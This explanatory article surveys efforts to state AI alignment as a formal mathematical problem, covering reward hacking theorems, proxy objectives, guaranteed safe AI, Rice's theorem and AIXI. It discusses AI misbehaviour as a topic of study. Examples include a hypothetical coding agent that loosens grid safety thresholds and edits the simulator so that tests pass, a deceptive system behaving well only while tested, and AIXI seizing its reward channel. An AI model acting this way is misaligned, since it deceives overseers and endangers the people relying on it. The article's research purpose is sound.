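# Attempts to give AI alignment a precise formal problem statement

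## What makes a problem statement precise

AI alignment is the problem of getting capable AI systems to do what people intend. Engineers train a system to do well on something they can write down or measure, which is often only a stand-in for what they want. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, gives the example of a content recommender whose makers want it to benefit its users. If they never define "benefit" and measure success by the time users spend on the platform, content that leaves people angry, misinformed or addicted can score well because it holds their attention. A similar mismatch could do more harm and be harder to undo in a system that acts on its own for days and can anticipate being corrected.

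The AI alignment problem is informal. It is stated in ordinary words, and people who agree on the words may still disagree about whether a given system satisfies them. Since the 2000s, researchers have tried to replace all or part of it with formal statements. A formal statement defines every term mathematically, so that a proof or a counterexample would settle the question. Researchers dispute whether alignment as a whole can be stated this way, but several parts of it can.

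### Conjectures and research goals

A conjecture is a definite claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted, whereas "understand turbulence" and "make AI safe" are research goals. The difference lies in how people check a proposed solution, and has little to do with difficulty or importance. Reviewers check a proof of a conjecture against a statement fixed in advance, but for a research goal they must also judge whether the result is what people wanted, and there may be no agreed way to do that.

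A recent test of AI models in physics reached this boundary. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished calculations from other physicists. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the testers showed it the human solutions, it found errors in them, and the corrected count was 49 out of 50. The model could show that official answers were wrong because each question had a right answer that did not depend on who set it. Raju plans no second version of the test because physicists had already contributed the hardest well-defined calculations they could, and what remains is open research, which he said is "not an evaluation."

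### A single sentence about zeros

The Riemann hypothesis is about as clean as a conjecture gets. It concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and there is exactly one smooth way (mathematicians call it analytic continuation) to extend it to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2:

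if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then Re(s) = 1/2.

People cared about the Riemann hypothesis because of prime numbers. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on the error in that estimate. But the statement of the hypothesis does not mention primes, and people can check an answer without knowing why it matters. A single zero off the line would have refuted the hypothesis, and a finite computation could have confirmed that zero.

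On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof that no such zero exists, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it ran to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and that it had passed a full set of machine checks by the next day. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, more than two hundred times shorter, with identical theorem statements. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, 265 pages long in its second draft, still left thirteen of the steps as hypotheses to be filled in. Mathematicians could therefore know that the theorem was true well before they could follow why, but only because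 its statement can be understood without the proof.

Even a clear statement can become false when someone translates it into a formal language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

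A two-line statement is easy to read, but others rest on thousands of lines of definitions. For one of these, a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, the blogger knew of no human who had carefully checked all the definitions. In the blogger's view, the best evidence that the statement was right was that the code proved it. A proof is good evidence against an accident like the Fermat one, since a false statement has no proof, but it is much weaker evidence against a statement that is accidentally too easy. Levine lists this failure, a correct proof of something weaker than the mathematician meant, among the faults a theorem-proving tool might show in use.

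The Riemann proof also started an argument about alignment. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) suggested that an AI able to work through 175,000 Lean files might do the same for safety research. A commenter replied that this depends on whether there is anything to find. Nobody had that worry about the Riemann hypothesis, since either all the nontrivial zeros were on the critical line or at least one was not.

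### A question that came from physics

The Yang–Mills problem began with a type of theory that the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954. Theories of this type now describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists calculate with them through approximations and computer simulations, and the results agree with experiment. But physicists lacked a proof that the full theory, without the approximations, makes mathematical sense.

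In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis and this one among them. The official descriptions appear in Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles's *The Millennium Prize Problems*. The description of this one is by Jaffe and Witten, who admit in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* that mathematics did not yet have "a precise definition of quantum gauge theory in four dimensions" (gauge theories are the family to which Yang–Mills theory belongs). They therefore had to choose what would count. Their statement is short:

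whichever compact simple gauge group G one starts from, there exists a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory on R⁴ with a mass gap Δ > 0.

The gauge group G is the group of symmetries the theory is built from, and R⁴ is four-dimensional space-time. The mass gap is the easy part to define. Every quantum field theory has an energy operator H whose lowest value, the energy of empty space, is 0. A mass gap means that H has no values strictly between 0 and some positive number Δ, so exciting empty space takes at least Δ of energy. Physicists need the mass gap to explain why the nuclear force is strong but short-ranged.

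Making the Yang–Mills problem precise meant choosing what "exists" requires. Jaffe and Witten require the theory to satisfy axioms at least as strong as two published sets, which define quantum field theories in general. To make it a *Yang–Mills* theory, they also require its quantum fields to correspond to certain expressions in the classical theory, and its short-distance behaviour to agree with physicists' predictions "as described in textbooks". They concede in a footnote that an exact one-to-one correspondence of this kind does not exist. They also leave "non-trivial" undefined, whereas in the Riemann hypothesis it means only "not a negative even integer".

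These extra demands matter because mathematicians have long known how to construct a theory of particles that have mass and never interact. That theory satisfies the usual axioms and has a mass gap, so without the extra demands, a standard textbook construction would be enough to win the million-dollar prize.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof of the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem. The mass gap half was still open in late November. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company described its new manuscripts as raw research data and said that it had asked outside experts to organize their assessment. Five physicists and mathematicians, including Jaffe, assessed the Yang–Mills proof. According to their fourth statement, Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), a computer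 can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

In *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), the physics blogger 4 gravitons recalls a field in which one person might be convinced they had solved the problem while another was equally convinced that the solution was no good. The blogger had therefore expected AI to take longer over Yang–Mills, because a solver would have to persuade people that a particular approach solved the problem. The forecast was wrong about the timing but right about where human work would be needed, since the committee spent its effort on what the theorem said rather than on whether its steps were valid.

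### Five questions for a formal statement

Alignment is much more like Yang–Mills than like Riemann. It began outside mathematics, and whoever formalizes it has to choose the mathematics that will stand for it. The two examples suggest five questions to put to any such choice:

- Does every term in it have a definition?
- Would a proof or a counterexample settle it?
- Does it rule out trivial solutions?
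- Would a solution apply to systems that people can build?
- What part of the informal problem does it leave out?

A statement can do well on the first of these and badly on the second. Defining X carefully doesn't make "There is a good definition of X" any easier to refute, because "good" is still a matter of opinion. Yang–Mills has a milder form of this problem. A construction can win the prize, but a refutation would have to show that *no* theory meets the requirements. Although some of those requirements refer to textbooks, a defender could always object that the refuter had read them too strictly.

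Trivial solutions are a constant problem in safety work. A switched-off computer harms nobody and never resists its operators, so it satisfies any definition of safety that requires only those two things. Non-interacting particles are the equivalent trivial solution in physics. In both cases the remedy is to add a requirement that the trivial solution fails, and the author then has to state that requirement precisely too.

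A result can be true without applying to anything real. Before 2026 mathematicians had proved a great deal about quantum field theories, but, as Jaffe and Witten explain, most of those proofs were for space-times of two or three dimensions or for a compact approximation to the real one, which are simpler worlds than ours. Much of the mathematics of alignment makes a similar simplification by assuming that agents have unlimited computing power.

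Jaffe and Witten list three properties that the theory of the nuclear force must have to match the observed world. The prize problem includes only one, the mass gap. It leaves out the quarks themselves, their confinement (the reason nobody ever sees a quark alone), and a property called chiral symmetry breaking. The description names all of these as natural extensions, so a reader knows how much of the physics a full solution would leave out. Formal work on alignment does not always come with a list of what it omits.

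### The common vocabulary

Most formal statements about alignment use the same few terms from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. A simple example, a delivery robot, is enough to define them.

The robot stands in a corridor with a parcel that is for door A or door B, each with probability 1/2. The label is smudged. The robot can scan the label, and each scan gives the right letter with probability 0.8, independently of earlier scans. It can also leave the parcel at one of the doors, which ends the task.

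The *state* is the true situation, here the door the parcel is for and whether the robot still has it. An *observation* is what the robot sees, here the letter from a scan. Its *actions* are to scan, to leave the parcel at A, or to leave it at B. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, based on what the agent has observed so far. "Scan once, then leave the parcel at the door the scan indicates" is a policy. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step and that its designers build or train it to accumulate. This robot receives −1 for each scan, +10 for the right door and −20 for the wrong one.

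Together these make up a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of acting step by step in a world that the agent sees only in part. Written out, a POMDP consists of

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- the probability of each starting state;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the probability Z(o | s′, a) that the agent then observes o;
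- the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many versions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, but the robot example doesn't use one.

A *utility function* U assigns a number to each outcome or each whole history of events, with higher meaning more preferred. Adding up the rewards along a history gives one utility function, though a utility function need not be a sum of this kind. There is also a difference of role. A reward is a signal that reaches the agent, while a utility function ranks what happens whether or not any signal reports it. Since the robot cannot know which history will occur, it can only compare averages. The *expected utility* of a policy π is the utility of each possible history h, weighted by the probability of that history under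 the policy:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h), summed over all histories h.

With the total reward as utility, four policies for the robot compare as follows.

| Policy | Chance of the right door | Average number of scans | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the parcel at A without scanning | 0.50 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Scan once and follow the reading | 0.80 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Scan until one letter is two readings ahead | 0.94 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
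| Scan until one letter is three readings ahead | 0.98 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The third policy is the best of all possible policies, not just of these four. The probability that A is the right door depends only on how many more A readings than B readings there have been, so the best rule is to stop at some fixed lead, and a lead of two has the highest expected utility. "Which policy has the highest expected utility in this POMDP?" is therefore a fully formal problem statement, and its answer can be proved.

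The proof assumes that the numbers in the model are correct. Some of them describe the world, and they can be wrong. Levine gives the example of a drone with friendly goals that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Other numbers describe what people want, and they can be wrong too. Suppose a parcel left at the wrong door has a utility of −200 for the customer, not −20, because it contains medicine. The best rule is then to wait for a lead of four. The robot, with −20 in its reward, still stops at a lead of two, and its expected utility for the customer is −5.3.

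## The gap between a stated objective and the intended one

The delivery robot carrying medicine follows its reward perfectly but serves the customer badly. Its reward is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the *true objective*, which is what the customer wants. Several researchers have expressed both as functions and asked when doing better on the proxy means doing worse on the true objective. They take the true objective as fixed and do not address how a machine might infer it from a human.

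### Hackable proxies

*Reward hacking* is what happens when a system scores well on the proxy and badly on what people wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They fix an environment and a set of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The two reward functions are *hackable* on that set if it contains policies π and π′ such that

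J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true objective are *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the proxy can lower the true objective, though it may leave the true objective unchanged. Under this definition, tampering with the reward signal is a special case of hacking.

The delivery robot fails this test. Waiting for a lead of four instead of two would lower its expected reward from 5.3 to 3.3 and raise the customer's expected utility from −5.3 to 2.6. A smaller example shows how easily a designer could miss the problem:

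| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

A learning system that moves from A to B raises both the proxy and the true value, so a designer watching it would conclude that the proxy works. Moving from B to C raises the proxy again but lowers the true value from 2 to 0.

Suppose the designer notices the problem with C and cuts its proxy value from 4 to 1. The proxy values of A, B and C are now 1, 3 and 1, and the proxy no longer reverses the true order of any pair of these policies. But the system may also choose between policies at random. If it runs B a quarter of the time and C the rest, its true value is 0.5 and its proxy value is 1.5. This mixture has a higher proxy value than A but a lower true value, so the repaired proxy is hackable too.

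A better repair would not have helped unless it copied the true objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both.

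The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant, then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixtures of the best and the worst cover every value in between. Any other policy π therefore has the same value as a mixture with a share α of the best policy under one reward function, and a mixture with a share β under the other. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward function and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. So α = β for every policy, and the rankings agree. In the example, A has the same value as a mixture with a half share of B on the true objective and a zero share on the repaired proxy. The mixture that broke the repair has a quarter share of B, which is halfway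 between. The only safe proxy value for A is 2, which makes the proxy equal to the true value plus one.

Stationary policies need a different argument, because a system without memory cannot toss a coin once and keep following the result, but the conclusion is the same. It also holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. The conclusion changes when there are finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues show that if at least two of those policies behave differently, every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In their example, a robot can clean any selection of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning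 the bedroom and kitchen together.

This is a proper theorem, but the definition behind it is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it wrongly orders even one pair among infinitely many policies, even if no learning process would ever find that pair. The order of the pair makes no difference either, so a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change while leaving the plates dirty. Skalse and colleagues point out that nobody should worry about that case. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

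Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure failure against a starting point. They choose a base policy, such as typical human driving, and consider proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the base policy. If A is the base policy in the original example, choosing C is reward hacking, because C's true value is 0 and A's is 1. If C's true value were 1.5, Skalse and colleagues would still call the proxy hackable, because B is better than C, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not, because C is better than A. Designers can sometimes meet this weaker standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a method for correcting proxies produces ones that are not hackable in this sense.

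### What happens to omitted features

The hackability theorem proves that a bad step exists, but not that a system will take it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the system must take such a step. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes that a human cares about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute can require reducing another, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

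"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is their sum, the squares of the four may add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Taking zero as the minimum for each attribute, the system might pass through these states:

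| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The platform improves for a while, but then the gains in revenue and engagement quality become too small to make up for what the users lose.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. If pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any such proxy eventually takes the true utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the first condition, given some technical assumptions.

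The same model also allows some solutions. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, then any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility, but the robot must then protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can keep replacing the proxy. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, so the human's best move is to switch it off at once, which is the trivial solution again. But if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts, the human can always name the attributes that currently matter most and gain at every step. This works only if the robot does not interfere with the human's corrections.

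### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer might respond to these results by writing a more detailed proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much detail would be enough. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an AI system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

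The true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent has a proxy r̂ and complete knowledge of its environment, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare its performance with two baselines:

- the *contemporary value* V₀, the best that a policy can do if it reflects no information about the environment or the true reward;
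- the *primordial value* V̄, the best expected true reward from expertly maximizing a reward function that has nothing to do with the true one.

An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. In the intended settings, V̄ is therefore close to zero and V₀ is well above it. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold V† between the two, so incompetence is safe in this model.

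If the agent is to reach V†, their first theorem requires that

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p.

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about the designer's preferences. On the right, p is the average probability, across possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome it aims for, taken for the outcome where this average is highest. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares a coin that lands heads with probability V† to one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent expertly maximizes the best unrelated objective. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The division by p is needed because the safe outcome the designer describes may be unattainable, so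 the designer has to supply roughly 1/p alternatives.

With V† = 0.5 and both p and V̄ + σ̄/2 at one in a billion, D is about 14 bits and the bound is about 14 billion bits. That fits in a file of less than two gigabytes, but a designer who conveyed it by answering yes-or-no questions would need to give at least 14 billion answers. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts, terabytes per outcome for millions or billions of outcomes. Their estimate uses the length of a full description of an outcome, whereas D depends on the number of bits needed to pick out a safe one. These two numbers are close only if almost no outcomes are safe.

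The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned a blackout in Leeds is bad could infer nothing about a blackout in Bradford. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If the cells are broad, though ("the lights stay on" might be one), p could be close to 1 and the bound would be much weaker. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on how well human preferences generalize, and they leave a fuller treatment of that to future work.

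One example is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is to keep the number of outages low and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch either fault after noticing it, but there are too many such faults to list in advance.

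A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. Under a mild condition, there is some proxy and some limit on optimization at which the agent does better than V₀, however few bits the designer can send. Developers already impose such limits by stopping training early or keeping a model close to its starting point. The theorem establishes that a good limit exists but gives no way to find it.

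### Alignment as generalization

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give up on the single proxy. They represent the intended behaviour by a large population of separate requirements. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, which scores mistakes, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for how much loss is acceptable. The aim is to find a system h that minimizes the probability of failing a requirement drawn at random from the population:

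P[ average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ].

Aligned-PAC learning takes its name from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new ones. In Aligned-PAC learning, success must also carry over to new requirements.

One example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. The model can lower its average imitation loss by predicting more precisely where people drift on a wide road, while getting worse at handling rare hazards that barely affect the average. If imitation and hazard handling are separate requirements, hazards have their own distribution and threshold. Once the car meets the imitation requirement, imitating better gets no further credit and cannot make up for collisions.

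Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the *misalignment gap* as the loss above threshold, squared and averaged over the whole population of requirements, minus the same average over the requirements used in training. They show that the number of new requirements and the number of test examples needed to estimate the gap to within ε both grow as 1/ε², and that no method can do better in general. They also give a simpler pass-or-fail certificate, which tests a finished system on 922 fresh requirements with 139 examples each, about 128,000 in all. If the system misses more than 1% of the requirements in the population by over 0.05 each, on a loss scale from 0 to 1, it has at most a 1% chance of passing every test. Those numbers do not depend on how many requirements the population contains or how complicated the system is.

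The certificate is possible because it concerns only one finished system. This is a narrower question than hackability, where Skalse and colleagues ask whether *any* two policies are in the wrong order. Training a system to meet the requirements is harder than certifying one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to train a model, give more weight to the requirements it fails, train another, and let the system pick one of the models at random each time it runs. They prove that the result satisfies every training requirement if some model could satisfy them all by some margin and if each round of training comes close to the best possible result. The guarantee can require many rounds of training, nearly 37,000 for 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and 99% confidence.

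They do not prove that a system trained on some of the requirements will satisfy the others. Their main open problem is how many requirements the system would have to be trained on for that to hold. They have not yet stated this as a single conjecture, because finding the right assumptions is part of the task. Every guarantee also depends on the chosen population of requirements. A requirement that nobody thought of has probability zero, so held-out testing will never reveal that the system violates it.

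### Guaranteed safe AI

A system can also pass tests on samples and still fail in rare cases. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want stronger assurance for systems that could do great harm. They argue that testers can miss a flaw and that a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. They point to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

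"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a *guaranteed safe* AI system by three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The specification should encode the risks that society has agreed to accept. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and overstate the danger where it is uncertain. If a proof isn't feasible, the definition also allows a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

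The delivery robot illustrates all three. Its POMDP is the world model, and the specification is that the parcel goes to the wrong door at most 0.5% of the time. The proof is a short calculation. If the robot waits for a lead of k readings, its chance of error is 1/(1 + 4ᵏ), so a lead of four gives 1/257, or 0.39%. This assumes the scanner is right 80% of the time. If it is right only 70% of the time, the proof is still valid, but the real error rate is 3.3%. A cautious modeller would have assumed only that the scanner is right at least 70% of the time, and would have told the robot to wait for a lead of seven.

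For a general-purpose system, writing the specification is at least as hard as building the world model. "Never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed" requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite proposals for both but concede that neither is easy to formalize in general. Their programme is meant to produce a formal statement for each system and specification, and is not itself a conjecture.

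In 2026 proofs became much easier to produce, at least for ordinary software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how much work two landmark projects took before AI could help. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) says the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. The proofs average nearly 1.5 million lines per library, several times the length of seL4's.

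No human needs to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The libraries had clear specifications. A typical result from Anthropic is that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing had tried many inputs, but not every one within that limit. The world model is the processor's behaviour, which its designers had already defined. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But a library without memory errors can still be part of a recommender that makes its users miserable. The project reduced the work of verification, but the world model and specification of a general-purpose AI system are still as hard to write as before.

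### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that such guarantees are impossible in principle and cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Never issuing a forbidden command is a property of this kind, and being aligned presumably is too.

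No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever issue a forbidden command. This follows from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program P eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve for every P. Given any P, one can write a new program that runs P and then issues a forbidden command. The new program is safe exactly when P never stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem.

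That argument rules out a checker that works for *every* program, but a particular program can still have a proof, as seL4, CompCert and the 123 libraries do. A program that can print only messages from an approved list is provably safe in the sense that it never prints anything else. Developers can also require the program's author to supply a proof, and run only programs that come with one. A checker for finished proofs is easy to build. It will reject some safe programs that lack a proof, a drawback that is consistent with the argument.

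Rice's theorem also depends on programs having unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle any such question about it. In practice the search could take too long, and Yao (2025) bases an impossibility argument on this in *The Alignment Trap*. Yao argues that verifying the safety of a sufficiently flexible AI system is coNP-complete. This means that a single bad input quickly proves a system unsafe, but no known method can always confirm quickly that there are no bad inputs. Yao assumes that the system could implement any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that a safe system must not fail on any input. As with Rice's theorem, the difficulty comes from having to handle the worst case, and a developer can instead choose a system that is easier to check.

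Two of Yao's other arguments have similar gaps. Yao argues that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy picked at random would almost never be safe. That doesn't make safe policies hard to find, since whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers and are easy to name. Yao also argues that teaching a safety rule by example requires a complete list of the cases it covers, which people lack when they turn to machine learning. But the certificate from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua needs only a sample of requirements if people will tolerate a small rate of failure.

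The remaining question is whether developers can engineer very capable systems in a form that permits proof. Yao mentions Reluplex, an algorithm that can verify specific, bounded properties of neural networks. Programmers usually make more progress by changing the program until a proof is possible, and Claude had to patch bugs in some of the 123 libraries before it could prove anything about them.

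## AIXI and the alignment of an idealized reward maximizer

Researchers need an exact description of a very capable agent before they can prove how it would behave. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published one, called AIXI, in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition that no one could run as a program. It has unlimited computing power and starts with almost no knowledge, assuming only that some computer program could generate the world around it. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

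### The equation

AIXI and its environment take turns. In step k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. This continues until step m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing an action in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each Σ or max show what it ranges over. The last sum is over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

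The equation is easiest to read from right to left. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment: it takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far stay in the sum, so AIXI learns by elimination. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. The programs are deterministic, but a mixture of them can represent a noisy world.

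The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step m, the *horizon*, after which rewards no longer count. Max and Σ alternate because the agent chooses an action, the world responds, and the agent chooses again knowing the response. AIXI maximizes over its own choices and averages over the world's responses at each step until the horizon.

Most formal models of an agent leave something important to fill in. A POMDP requires transition probabilities, and Bayesian statistics requires a prior, the probabilities one starts with. For AIXI, someone chooses the possible actions and observations, the machine U and the horizon, and the equation determines everything else except how to break ties. This was much of AIXI's appeal. Hutter imagines releasing a robot with an AIXI brain into society and asks whether it would trust its teacher, threaten the teacher to get more reward, or "take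 drugs" by hacking its reward system. He argues that mathematicians could eventually settle such questions by proof because the robot's behaviour is exactly defined.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, calls AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights. Another agent may do better in any particular environment.

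### Seizing the reward

Hutter's guess about drugs was "likely no", because an addicted agent would die early and lose its future reward. However, according to the article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Researchers call taking control of the reward channel *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s that electrically stimulated the pleasure centre of rats' brains. *Reward tampering* is a broader term for interfering with the process that produces the reward.

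Suppose AIXI has ten steps left. Doing its intended task earns 0.5 a step, for a total of 5. It can instead use one step to seize the reward channel, which earns 0, and then give itself 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 9. AIXI's equation does not distinguish reward earned through the task from reward AIXI gives itself, so AIXI seizes the channel.

AIXI doesn't need to be sure that the attempt will work. Suppose that only two programs fit its experience so far. In the shorter one the attempt fails, and the agent goes back to work having lost a step, for a total of 4.5. In the longer one it succeeds. The difference in length determines what AIXI does:

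| Extra length of the program in which seizing works | Probability that it works | Expected total from trying | Expected total from honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/5 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 3 bits | 1/9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 4 bits | 1/17 | 4.8 | 5 |

With a horizon of m steps, trying to seize the channel is better whenever the probability of success exceeds 1/(m − 1). Over 1,000 steps, AIXI would try even if the program in which seizing works were nine bits longer than the one in which it fails. Hutter's argument about early death still applies if tampering is destructive. If seizing the channel broke the agent after fewer than five rewarded steps, honest work would be better.

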